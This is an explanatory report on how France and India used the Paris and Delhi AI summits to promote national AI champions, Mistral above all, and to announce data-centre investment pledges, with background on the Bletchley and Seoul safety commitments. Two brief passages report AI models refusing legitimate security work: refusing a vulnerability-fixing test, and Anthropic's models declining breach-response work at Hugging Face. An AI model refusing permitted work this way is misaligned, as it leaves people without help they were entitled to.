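# National champions and corporate investment announcements at the Paris and Delhi AI summits

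## What were the AI summits, and what did companies bring to the first two?

The AI summits are international meetings where heads of government, ministers and AI company executives discuss what to do about artificial intelligence. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024. France followed in Paris in February 2025 and India in New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland is due to host the next in Geneva in 2027.

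The AI summits began as discussions of the severe risks that the most capable AI models might pose. At Paris and New Delhi, the host governments also used them to promote their own AI companies and announce very large private investments, mostly in data centres. To judge whether this deal-making pushed safety aside, we need to know what companies promised at the first two summits, Bletchley and Seoul, and whether the hosts were already announcing investments there.

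### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

| Place | Dates | Official name | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | about 100 participants |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | 27 countries and the EU backed the ministers' statement |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit | over 1,000 participants |
| New Delhi | 16–21 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | some 600,000 recorded attendees |

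Britain deliberately kept the first summit small. Matt Clifford, who helped to plan it, cited the size of the venue and the wish for a tightly focused discussion, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The law firm White & Case's *Guardians of the AI Galaxy* (2023) reports that 100 representatives of politics and business attended and 28 countries took part. Even so, the official guest list included 40 industry and related organisations, half of them headquartered in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

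The Paris summit drew at least a thousand participants from over 100 countries. The New Delhi attendance figure is hard to compare with the others because it includes visitors to a public exhibition as well as invited delegates. The exhibition had more than 300 exhibitors, and India kept the event open for an extra day to meet demand. The Bletchley Park summit had no public exhibition.

The names changed too, from "safety" to "action" to "impact". Even before Paris, South Korea had dropped "safety" from the Seoul summit's name and added innovation and inclusion as core themes (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The name is weak evidence about the content, though. Companies made far more detailed safety promises at Seoul than at Bletchley.

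### Champions, pledges and data centres

The same Carnegie commentary warned France that other countries would have to believe that its concerns about AI were genuine, and that it was not simply protecting its own would-be AI champions. A national champion is a domestic company that a government singles out for promotion or support because it expects the company to serve national economic or strategic aims. The French example is Mistral AI, which develops language models.

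An investment pledge is a public statement that a company or fund intends to spend a sum, whether or not the statement is legally binding. In October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) pledged more than $5 billion by 2031 for new data centres in South Korea, according to The Korea Times' *AWS, global firms to invest $9 bil. in Korea to bolster AI* (2025). The announcement followed a meeting between the company's chief executive and the Korean president during a business summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. Leaders and companies therefore make such announcements at other meetings as well as at AI summits. AWS, the cloud arm of Amazon, is a hyperscaler, meaning a company that runs cloud data centres on a very large scale, as are Microsoft and Google.

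Companies usually give a data centre's size as its capacity, the electrical power it can draw, in megawatts (MW) or, for the largest sites, gigawatts (GW). In July 2026 the American chip designer NVIDIA announced that it would work with the Korean internet company Naver and the Canadian investor Brookfield to expand a data centre in Sejong, South Korea, to 200 MW. NVIDIA equated that capacity with roughly 100,000 of the processors used to train and run AI models (GPUs), which works out at about two kilowatts each.

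The Sejong site also shows why it is hard to say what counts as "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can run under its own control. Naver is Korean and the site is in Korea, but the chips are American and one partner is Canadian. Whether that counts as sovereign depends on how much of the supply chain a government thinks it must own, and governments and companies disagree about this. Britain leaned towards domestic capability in June 2026, when it justified a £1.1 billion plan for AI and chips by saying it needed to develop key technologies securely at home, according to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*.

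Many of the pledges concern data centres, partly for physical reasons. Microsoft, which has an obvious commercial interest, argues that the success of AI depends largely on computing capacity, connectivity and energy, and compares data centres to factories. A large site holds tens of thousands of expensive chips, so the sums are big. It also needs land and a very large power connection, and public authorities can speed up or delay both, which gives a company a reason to seek a president's goodwill. The president also has a reason to court the company, because it could serve the country's customers from machines abroad, but a local data centre brings construction work and something to show voters.

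Data centres also take years to build, often in phases, and a company can announce the whole programme long before it has financed the later phases. The AWS pledge in Korea, for example, runs for about six years. If demand falls in the meantime, a company can slow down or stop building, unless it has signed contracts that prevent it. Companies can therefore announce a large figure for a data centre and still have plenty of room to spend less later.

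### Bletchley Park: companies agree to outside testing

Companies brought to Bletchley mostly information and a promise of access. Seven had published their AI safety policies beforehand at the British government's request, according to UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). On the second day, ten companies joined a smaller group of governments to discuss testing new models. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

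The chair's summary of that session, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), divides responsibility for testing between developers and governments. Developers would remain responsible for devising and running safety tests on their own models. Governments would ensure that outsiders also evaluated "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones, before and after release. The tests were meant to detect capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety, or cause significant harm to society. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, a public body, to do this work. The institute's first milestone was to have an evaluation process ready in time for the next generation of models, including those due for release in 2024.

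The UK government described the agreement as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging whether their models were safe. That was a real change of principle, and it is what "state-led testing" means here. But the wording was soft. Participants "recognised" and "acknowledged" points, governments "planned" actions, and many of the plans were qualified with "as appropriate". The summary set no deadline for any company to hand over a model.

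Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release. Six months later, in late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had yet to give the institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. This promise, which most of the companies had reportedly not kept, is the baseline for Paris and New Delhi.

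### Seoul: sixteen companies and a deadline

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Besides the large American developers, the signatories included Mistral AI, the Korean companies Naver and Samsung Electronics, Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

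The central promise was a document with a due date. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each organisation undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the time of the next summit, in France. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for testing its most capable models for severe risks and for acting on the results. Under the Seoul text, a company writing one had to work through several steps:

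- assess the risks of a model across its life, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples;
- explain which measures would keep risks below the thresholds, such as changes to the model's behaviour or stronger security for unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model);
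- set out in advance what it would do if a model reached a threshold anyway.

As a last step, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no measure could bring the risk back under the threshold. They also promised to assign staff and resources to the work, to publish how they were carrying it out, and to explain what role, if any, outsiders such as governments and academics had in assessing the risks. They could withhold details if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society.

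All of this was voluntary. The companies set their own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments "as appropriate", and there was no penalty for missing the deadline or publishing a thin framework. But the deadline made the promise checkable in a way that the Bletchley agreement was not, because anyone could look up whether a signatory had published a framework by the time the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, less than nine months after Seoul. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gained further signatories as late as 7 February 2025. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues count twelve companies that published frameworks after Seoul.

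Twenty-seven nations also agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including AI helping people build biological or chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

A second company document from Seoul receives less attention but fits the later summits better. On 22 May, fourteen companies joined the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024). Six of them were Korean, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Summit Host South Korea Says World Must Cooperate on AI Technology*, and only two of those, Naver and Samsung, had also signed the safety commitments. The pledge covered risk management and the labelling of AI-generated content, as well as support for start-ups, training and jobs. The companies also committed to "sustaining our investment" in state-of-the-art models, but they named no amount, place or date, so this was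 an investment pledge only in a loose sense. Still, it shows that investment and domestic industry were part of the official programme before Paris.

### Money around the first two summits

Both hosts were involved in AI investment. As Bletchley opened on 1 November 2023, Britain announced that it was tripling its spending on public AI supercomputers to £300 million, according to the UK government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost*. The government had already announced £100 million of this in March and the largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, in September. Companies took part as suppliers to the state. Hewlett Packard Enterprise would build Isambard-AI with 5,000 Nvidia chips, while Dell and Intel were involved in a smaller machine in Cambridge. The stated purpose was partly safety, and the government's Frontier AI Taskforce was to have priority access for its work on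 severe risks. The government expected the machines to be running from summer 2024, but Isambard-AI was not fully in service until 2025.

Companies announced private investments 25 days after the Bletchley summit closed, at the separate Global Investment Summit at Hampton Court Palace. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said investors had committed £29.5 billion to Britain across all industries, according to ITPro's *Microsoft to invest billions in UK AI infrastructure as foreign interest surges* (2023). Microsoft's share was £2.5 billion over three years. Young (2023) reported in *Microsoft's $3.2 billion UK investment to drive AI growth* that Microsoft's figure first came out on the Monday and that the government presented it again, with details, on the Thursday.

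Microsoft's plan, set out in *Our investment in AI infrastructure, skills and security* (2023), included more than 20,000 advanced GPUs by 2026 and data centres in London and Wales, with northern England only a "potential" site. The same package addressed safety through GPU access for British researchers and cooperation with the AI Safety Institute. Britain had held its safety and investment summits on different dates and at different venues, but Sunak linked the two in a press release. Hughes (2023), in *Microsoft Bets Big on UK AI with $3.2bn Investment*, quotes him saying that Britain had "started the global conversation on AI earlier this month" and calling the investment further evidence of its leading role.

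South Korea's money was public and went to its chip industry. On 9 April 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol promised 9.4 trillion won by 2027, which BusinessLIVE's *South Korea to invest almost $7bn in AI* (2024) puts at about $6.9 billion, plus a 1.4 trillion won fund for AI chip companies. In the same announcement, the government said it planned to use the coming Seoul summit to lead on ethical standards for AI, according to Asia Business Daily's *Investment of 9.4 Trillion Won in AI Semiconductors*. Executives from Samsung and Naver attended the meeting where Yoon presented the plan, and both companies signed the safety commitments six weeks later.

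The day after the summit ended, Yoon announced a 26 trillion won ($19 billion) package for the chip industry. *South Korea announces $19 billion support package for chip industry* (Kim and Yang, 2024) reports the package without mentioning the summit, and the finance minister had said earlier that month that a package of more than 10 trillion won was coming. The timing may be a coincidence.

In May 2024, eleven days before the Seoul summit that Britain co-hosted, the American cloud company CoreWeave said it would invest £1 billion in the UK, including two data centres, according to AFP's *Britain attracts new £1 bn AI investment* (2024). The government celebrated £2 billion of technology investment that week, according to ITPro's *CoreWeave expansion tops off impressive week for UK tech investment*. The deals included a £250 million factory for medical scanner magnets and the $1.05 billion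 that the British self-driving company Wayve had raised from investors. City AM's *AI giant Coreweave in £1bn UK investment* linked Sunak's quotes in the week's AI announcements to the government's need for good economic news after poor local election results, a reason for the timing unrelated to Seoul.

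## How did France use the Paris summit to promote Mistral?

Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded Mistral AI in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both formerly of Meta (Nolan, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, 2026). The company publishes the weights of many of its models, so customers can download and run them on their own machines instead of renting access over the internet.

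By early 2025 Mistral was one of Europe's leading AI developers, but it was small by American standards. It had raised more than $1 billion, compared with OpenAI's $18 billion, and Loeve, writing for Reuters, put its reported valuation at €5.8 billion. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had released open models that beat Mistral's, and Mistral's 2024 revenue was only in the tens of millions of euros, according to Kowatek's *Mistral gets down to business*, a repost of a TechCrunch article.

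The French state had several reasons to back Mistral. "We are not in the race today," President Emmanuel Macron told CNN on the Thursday before the summit, in an interview that Egypt Independent carried. He feared that Europe would only consume AI and lose control over its direction. The state also had a financial stake in Mistral through Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, which was an early shareholder. It had already defended the company in Brussels during negotiations over the EU's AI Act, when France "wanted to protect this French nugget," Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French think tank IFRI told RFI.

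Microsoft had already announced a partnership with Mistral and an investment in the company in February 2024, according to Fortune's *Microsoft just invested in the OpenAI of Europe* (2024). When the partnership came up in the Assemblée nationale, a minister answered that France had no giant companies that could finance AI developers as Microsoft and Amazon did, according to the parliamentary record. The minister added that French talent had still produced models that ranked among the best in the world, and that Mistral was one of several companies managing to compete with American rivals.

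### The summit week

Mistral released its chatbot, Le Chat, as a phone app on Thursday 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened. On Sunday evening, Macron told television viewers to "go and download Le Chat" instead of ChatGPT. In TechCrunch's translation, he said that anyone who did so would be helping "a European champion, a French champion" and creating jobs in France, and that this was what sovereignty meant.

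That Sunday he also announced €109 billion of private AI investment in France. The projects included Mistral's first data centre, Piquard reported in *IA : avec l’annonce de « 109 milliards d’euros d’investissements » privés* (2025). Mensch presented it the same day on another channel, TF1, and put the cost at "several billion euros", according to Malay Mail's *French AI startup Mistral to invest several billion in first data centre* (2025). Mensch told Le Parisien that the site would be in Essonne, south of Paris, and would be operational "in the next few months", according to Capacity Media's *Europe's OpenAI rival Mistral to build billion-euro data centre in Paris*.

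At the time, Mistral trained and ran its models on machines belonging to American companies such as AWS and Microsoft. Mensch wanted "control over the whole value chain, from the machine to the software", according to BeBeez. It was unclear who would pay. The sum was far more than Mistral earned, and Kowatek noted that the company might bring in a partner or raise a new funding round.

On Monday 10 February Macron closed the first day of the summit with a speech, partly in English. The official transcript, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), quotes him as saying that "today, Peugeot and Citroën finalized an agreement with Mistral". He then urged European companies to "buy European", and argued that Americans, Chinese and Indians also prefer a very good product made at home.

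Peugeot and Citroën belong to the carmaker Stellantis, whose chairman, John Elkann, announced the deal at the summit. The first product would be a Mistral assistant in the carmaker's phone app, replacing the owner's manual by the end of the year. Elkann added that Stellantis and Mistral were already doing "a lot of things jointly", so the summit was partly a chance to publicise existing work.

On the same day, Helsing (2025), a European defence company that makes strike drones, announced that it and Mistral would develop AI systems for defence. According to Desmarais, in *Here's what has been announced at the AI Action Summit*, Mistral also signed the European champions initiative, a €150 billion investment plan. General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm and Mistral shareholder, led the initiative.

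Two more customers came up in Mensch's TF1 interview. France Travail, the national employment agency, was using Mistral's models to help jobseekers find vacancies, and the utility company Veolia was using them to run its wastewater plants more efficiently. In *A New Era of Sovereign AI*, the French engineering software maker Dassault Systèmes announced that Mistral's business products were available on its Outscale cloud. This deal is sometimes grouped with the others, but it was announced at a different Paris event, Adopt AI.

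### What the state gave, and what it only said

Macron's endorsement cost the state nothing and probably had some effect. During the summit week, Le Chat was the most downloaded iPhone app in France. It ranked 66th in Germany and was outside the top 100 in Spain, Italy and Britain. Since the app was the same everywhere, the difference suggests that the attention it got in France increased downloads there, although French users may have favoured a French product without the president's advice. Worldwide, Le Chat remained small compared with ChatGPT. It passed one million downloads two weeks after launch, according to TechCentral.ie's *ChatGPT competitor Le Chat surpasses 1m downloads* (2025), while ChatGPT had 200 million weekly users the previous August.

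Mistral needed corporate and public-sector customers more than downloads, because it expected to earn its money from them. Nicolas Dufourcq, the head of Bpifrance, told the summit that "everyone has to work with Mistral." He said he needed the company to reach €500 million in revenue in 2025, at least a fivefold increase in a year. Bpifrance was a Mistral shareholder as well as a state investment bank.

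Public contracts are better evidence of support. France Travail was a customer before the summit began. In *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025), the government promised to use public procurement to support the French AI sector and cited Mistral as proof that a developer can do more with less computing power. A December 2025 framework agreement with the Ministry for the Armed Forces gave the forces and affiliated bodies access to Mistral's tools, according to Sacra's *Mistral Joins Europe's Sovereign AI Stack*. Such an agreement mainly sets the terms on which public bodies can order, so it is weaker evidence of revenue than a purchase of a stated size.

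The state's money came mostly through its financial institutions. On the Friday before the summit, Bpifrance promised €10 billion for the French AI sector as a whole by 2029. Bpifrance later lent directly to Mistral and bought more of its shares. It also joined Mistral, Nvidia and the Emirati fund MGX in a venture to build a very large campus near Paris. *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI et NVIDIA annoncent la création d’une JV* (2025) presents the venture as a continuation of agreements reached at the summit.

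The deals with Stellantis, Veolia and Helsing were private. Macron mentioned one of them from the stage, and "buy European" was only an appeal.

### From "several billion" to 13,800 chips

The first large, firm commitment behind the data-centre pledge came in March 2026, when Mistral borrowed $830 million (€722 million) from seven banks to buy 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips (Laurent, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*, 2026). That is about $60,000 a chip if the whole loan went on them. The lenders included Bpifrance and Japan's MUFG, and most of the others were French.

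The chips were for the site at Bruyères-le-Châtel in Essonne that Mistral had announced in February 2025, and would bring its capacity there to 44 MW. Eclairion, a French specialist, built the data centre. At the time of the loan, Mistral planned to start operating it in the second quarter of 2026, according to heise's *European AI Autonomy*. The planned start was at least fourteen months after Mensch had spoken of "the next few months".

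Mistral announced larger plans before this one was complete. They included a €1.2 billion site in Sweden, starting at 23 MW. VentureBeat reported that by May 2026 Mistral was describing a €4 billion programme across France and Sweden, with a target of 200 MW. The €4 billion presumably includes the Swedish site and at least part of the "several billion" from the summit, so adding these sums together would count some of the money twice.

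In July 2026 Microsoft agreed to use some of Mistral's European capacity. Eighteen months earlier, Mistral had been renting machines from Microsoft. The agreement gives Mistral a wealthy customer, but it also means that a large American cloud provider will occupy part of the infrastructure that Mistral promotes as a European alternative.

In August Mistral raised its goal to as much as 1 GW across Europe by 2030 and began selling the capacity in advance. According to Stanciuc's *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (2026), customers commit money now, for around five years with no early exit, and receive "European Compute Units" to spend on Mistral's computing services once the machines exist. Mistral can show these commitments to lenders when it borrows to build. Customers take the risk that the machines arrive late or never.

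The 1 GW is a conditional maximum for 2030, although the headline reads as if that amount had been sold. Mistral trained its newest model on a 10 MW cluster, a hundredth of that capacity.

The first five organisations to sign were ASML, a Dutch company that makes the machines that print advanced chips; Amadeus, a Spanish travel-technology company; and, from France, Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and the state financial institution Caisse des Dépôts. ASML had led Mistral's €1.7 billion funding round in September 2025. Stanciuc points out that an order from an investor is weaker evidence of open-market demand, and the same caution applies to an order from the state that is promoting the company.

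### Is it a French company?

Mistral has French founders and headquarters and trained its latest model in France, but its capital comes from many countries. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion, in a round led by South Korea's Samsung Electronics, according to FW.MEDIA's *Avec 3 milliards d’euros, MISTRAL change de métier* (2026). The state of Luxembourg and funds managed by the American firm BlackRock joined as new investors. Existing shareholders ASML, Bpifrance, Nvidia and several American venture capital firms invested more.

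FW.MEDIA calculates that if all €3 billion went on new shares, those shares make up less than 14.3% of the company (3 divided by 21), and Samsung has only part of them. The round therefore did not make Mistral foreign-owned.

Mistral's valuation rose by about 80% in a year, from €11.7 billion, but €3 billion of the new figure is cash raised in the latest round. Without that cash, the company's value rose by about 54%, which is still fast. Mistral called the round the largest ever for a private European technology company, though American laboratories raise far more.

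Mistral's reliance on Nvidia's chips challenges the label more than its ownership does. Nvidia is also a shareholder, and most of the money Mistral borrowed in March 2026 was for Nvidia products. American developers buy from Nvidia too, but their own government sets the export rules, whereas Mistral would need the US government's goodwill to keep expanding.

Mistral has prominent customers, including Stellantis, TotalEnergies, Siemens and the state railway SNCF. In 2026 it added Airbus, BMW and the state electricity company EDF, according to ActuIA's *EDF, BMW, Airbus*, but the article's headline also says that concrete contracts "remain sparse". The Next Web's *Mistral launches Industrial Engineering AI with Airbus, BMW and EDF* notes that Mistral gave no contract values when it launched its industrial products with these three customers. All three also run large AI programmes of their own.

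### How far behind is Large 4?

Mistral previewed its flagship model, Large 4, on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October, after three more weeks of training. It scores close to the Chinese open models and well below the best American ones.

| Test | Mistral Large 4 | A leading Chinese open model | A leading American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, coding agents | 41% | GLM-5.3: 40% | Mythos 5.1: 60.9% |
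| DAYJOB, 60 software engineering tasks | 13.9% | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 16.7% | Claude Sonnet 5.5: 50.6% |

The Terminal-Bench figures for the two open models come from Mistral itself, and the score for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 comes from Nolan. The second row is from Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a benchmark that tests judgement as well as working code. Anthropic and OpenAI account for most of the American lead on *DAYJOB*, as Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 16.1%, just above Mistral.

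Mistral's Large 4 did less well in independent rankings across many tests than in coding. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave the preview version 38 points on its Intelligence Index, making it the best model from outside the United States and China. It still trailed open models from four Chinese companies, according to *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026). Artificial Analysis had given the best American models 53 in September, but the 15-point gap is approximate because the company was revising the index that autumn. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports that the finished model scored 26 on a later version of the index and came tenth of 23. The drop reflects the change of index and doesn't mean the model got worse.

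Some of Mistral's own claims are overstated. Its vice president of science, Pierre Stock, called Large 4 the best open model for cybersecurity, but Mistral's chart of the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index shows it at 51%, behind two Chinese open models at 56% and 57%. Mistral also reports a score of 82% on a test of reproducing and fixing real software vulnerabilities, higher than any other model. But Maier points out that several leading American models score near zero on this test because they refuse the task, so the result partly measures a model's willingness to do it.

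Mistral's use of its limited resources is more impressive. It trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips, and on one index of coding agents the model matches GLM-5.3 while using 47% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per task. This efficiency matters a good deal because Mistral is short of chips and capital.

### Mensch's "off button"

At the Delhi summit in February 2026, Mensch argued that a model that trails the leaders can still be worth buying if the buyer fears losing access to theirs. As AI takes a larger share of the economy, he said, every government, hospital and company that runs it needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button", and depending on a foreign provider that could withdraw the service is an unacceptable risk (Nolan, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026).

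Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, responded at the same summit that complete self-containment is unrealistic for any country and that real sovereignty means "owning and using best-in-class technology". In practice, he wanted countries to build their own systems on top of American ones.

Mensch got an example of his point four months later, in June 2026, when a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for nearly three weeks. Stock has since argued that nobody can cut off a model in this way once its weights are public. He is right about the model itself, because a hospital with a copy of Large 4 on its own servers can keep using it whatever Washington or Mistral decides.

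The argument is weaker as a case for Mistral in particular, because Chinese open models offer the same protection. When the American company Hugging Face, which hosts open models, was responding to a breach of its servers in July 2026, Anthropic's models refused much of the work, so its team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Stock replies that China may restrict its models too, and that someone could alter a model to leak a customer's secrets. The second worry is a good reason to prefer a trusted supplier. But Mistral's documentation lists models from Z.ai and DeepSeek beside its own (Mistral, 2026), which suggests that the company considers them safe enough for at least some uses.

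Mensch's argument about the button also does not cover chips. If the US banned exports, the processors already in Essonne would keep running, so Mistral could still protect customers from losing their current models overnight. But it could not buy the next generation of chips, so it cannot yet promise to keep growing if the United States objects, and it has already promised customers capacity that it has yet to build.

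### Did promotion build the company, or run ahead of it?

On a favourable reading, the French state helped Mistral grow from a small laboratory into a viable European supplier. When Macron called it a champion, Mistral rented its machines from American companies and had announced a data centre without saying how it would pay for it. Twenty months later, it had used its own cluster to train the strongest model from outside the United States and China, and large companies had committed to its services for years ahead.

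On a sceptical reading, politicians promoted Mistral more than its progress justified. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026) describes the champion's costume as "oversized" for such a young company, but praises what Mistral has built since. The data centre took much longer than Mensch had suggested. The chips are American, and Dutch and Korean investors led the two largest funding rounds.

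The sceptics are right about February 2025, when Macron was promoting an ambition and an app that was popular only in France. Their view is too harsh for the company in late 2026, because the machines and the model now exist. It is unclear how much of this progress Mistral owes to the summit, since it had raised over $1 billion before Macron's broadcast, and ASML and Samsung had their own commercial reasons to invest.

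The state's clearest contribution is financial. Bpifrance was an early shareholder, helped pay for the chips and invested again in September 2026, and Caisse des Dépôts is buying capacity in advance. This support began before the summit and might well have continued without it. The support also makes Mistral's commercial strength harder to judge, because several of its best-known customers are state bodies or shareholders and the company has not published what its industrial clients pay.

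## What made up the €109 billion announced at Paris?

Macron first gave the figure of €109 billion in a television interview on 9 February 2025, the evening before the summit opened. It was the sum of separate plans by foreign and French investors. The Cour des comptes, the French national audit office, noted in a November 2025 report on the government site Vie publique that most of the money was for data centres and computing power. Macron called it private investment, so it presumably excluded the €10 billion that the state bank Bpifrance had promised two days earlier.

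In his speech on the Monday, Macron said only that the investment would come in "the years to come", while BeBeez's *What France's Stargate-style billion-euro data centre announcements mean for its AI ambitions* (2025) reported a period of five years. He also said that the investment would be "confirmed" at the summit. Three months later, his government more accurately called the same €109 billion "investment intentions" in France Diplomatie's *8e édition du Sommet Choose France* (2025).

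### The investors

Reuters published a breakdown, which it described as partial, using details from the French president's office (the Élysée) and the companies. *Details of 110 billion euros in investment pledges at France's AI summit* (Stargardter, 2025) lists eight investors but gives no sum for one of them, Mistral. The table shows the other seven and adds the French telecoms group Iliad.

| Investor | Nationality | Sum | Purpose | End date | Legal status in February 2025 | First made public |
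|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, through the fund MGX | Emirati | €30–50 billion | AI campus of up to 1 GW | None given | Framework agreement; €50 billion is a conditional ceiling | 6 February 2025 |
| Brookfield | Canadian | €20 billion | AI infrastructure, including up to €15 billion for data centres | 2030 | Strategic partnership with the government | 8 February 2025 |
| Fluidstack | British | €10 billion for a first phase | AI supercomputer | In operation by 2026 | Memorandum of understanding | February 2025 |
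| Digital Realty | American | Up to €6 billion | Data centres around Paris and in Marseille | None given | Company plan; conditional ceiling | February 2025 |
| Amazon | American | €1.2 billion, within a €6 billion plan | Cloud infrastructure | 2031 | Company plan; repeated pledge | May 2024 |
| Apollo | American | $5 billion (€4.8 billion) | Energy for AI | None given | First tranche of funding provided | February 2025 |
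| Iliad | French | €3 billion | Mostly data centres | None given | Company plan already under way | February 2025 or earlier |
| Equinix | American | €630 million, within a €750 million plan | Data centres around Paris and in Bordeaux | None given | Company plan, partly built | February 2025 or earlier |

The three largest pledges, from the Emirates, Brookfield and Fluidstack, come to €80 billion, or 73% of the total, if the Emirates invest the maximum. That maximum is a conditional ceiling, so reaching it depends on later decisions. The three pledges rested on a framework agreement, a partnership and a memorandum of understanding. The last of these is a signed statement of intent that usually binds neither side to spend or build. The plans that were furthest along, such as those of Equinix and Iliad, were among the smallest.

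Equinix opened a €350 million data centre at Meudon, outside Paris, as the summit began, with the French industry minister present. If that building is part of the €630 million, Equinix had already spent more than half of the money. Iliad's €3 billion, too, referred to continuing investment plans rather than a new deal, according to Lennighan (2025), in *Iliad to spend €3 billion on AI*.

Fluidstack, which rents out computing power for AI, proposed to start building in the third quarter of 2025 and to use 1 GW of nuclear power, according to GZERO Media's *France's nuclear power supply to fuel AI* (2025). It would have had little more than a year to get the first phase running by the end of 2026. The partners in the Emirati campus, by comparison, expect to open their first phase in 2028.

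### How much depends on the Emirates

The Emirati investment would make up 46% of the €109 billion if it reached its maximum of €50 billion. Together with Brookfield's €20 billion, it would make up 64%.

Desmarais, citing Le Monde, put the Emirati investment at €30 to €50 billion. If the Emirates invested only €30 billion and everyone else paid in full, the total would fall to €89 billion, and the two largest investors would still account for 56% of it.

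Macron's total almost certainly counted the Emirati investment at €50 billion. The other investors in the table come to about €50.5 billion, counting all €6 billion of Amazon's plan. If the Élysée had counted only €30 billion from the Emirates, another €28.5 billion would have to come from investors that Reuters left out. That is more than Brookfield's pledge, and it is hard to see why the government would not have announced it. Macron's office also said the Emirati investment "might total" €50 billion, according to Firstpost's *President Macron reveals private sector investment of 109 billion euros* (2025).

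This part of the money is only loosely "private", since MGX, the largest "private" investor in the French plan, is a sovereign wealth fund owned by a foreign state. The Emirates had diplomatic as well as commercial reasons to invest. *AI Servers a la Carte* (2025), a note on the agreement by the law firm Morgan Lewis, lists benefiting from European know-how and building closer economic and geopolitical ties with the EU as reasons. French public money may also be involved, since Bpifrance later joined the venture that is to build the campus.

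In May 2025 the partners put the campus's first phase at €8.5 billion, 17% of the €50 billion ceiling. They also raised the planned capacity to 1.4 GW by 2030.

### What is missing from the list

The highest figures for each pledge in the table add up to about €100.5 billion, which leaves €8.5 billion of Macron's total unexplained. If the Élysée counted only €1.2 billion for Amazon, the amount the company had promised at an earlier summit, the gap is €13.3 billion.

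Several companies could account for the gap. Desmarais names the telecoms company Orange and the defence group Thales as contributors, without giving sums, and BeBeez adds the Swedish cloud company Evroc. Mistral's own data centre, at "several billion euros", would cover a good part of the gap. Prologis, an American warehouse owner that the business magazine Managers lists among the February investors, would too. In May, Prologis announced €6.4 billion for France. Nearly €1 billion of that was for warehouses, which leaves around €5.4 billion for four data-centre projects that it expects to complete only by 2035.

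Probably few names are missing. In January 2026, France's Ministère chargé de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique counted 13 developers that had announced projects at the Paris summit or at two later investment events (*Rencontres des Centres de données*, 2026). The gap is therefore no reason to think that Macron invented part of the total. The well-known pledges are a bigger source of uncertainty, because the two Emirati figures differ by €20 billion, which is more than the unexplained remainder on either count.

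### Why the sums are not comparable

The investors' figures varied in what they covered. Brookfield plans a site at Cambrai, in northern France, through its data-centre company, Data4, and expects to invest more than €10 billion there if the site reaches 1 GW. The United Arab Emirates offered up to €50 billion for a campus also planned at about 1 GW.

Chips probably explain most of the difference. NVIDIA estimates that 200 MW at its Korean site supports roughly 100,000 GPUs, so 1 GW would support about 500,000. Mistral borrowed roughly €52,000 per chip in March 2026. At that rate, filling a 1 GW site would cost around €26 billion, on top of the building and its power supply. An operator such as Data4 can have its tenants pay for the chips, whereas the maximum Emirati investment looks large enough to cover the chips as well as the building and power supply.

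If Brookfield's tenants buy their own chips, total spending on French data centres could be higher than the pledges suggest. But much of any money spent on chips would go to Nvidia in the United States, so French builders and suppliers would receive much less than €50 billion from a €50 billion campus in France.

### How small was Big Tech's share?

The American hyperscalers supplied very little of the Paris total. Amazon is the only one on the Reuters list, and its share is 1% if the Élysée counted the €1.2 billion, or 5.5% if it counted the whole €6 billion plan. Google, Meta and Microsoft are not on the list, although Microsoft has a €4 billion plan to expand its French data centres.

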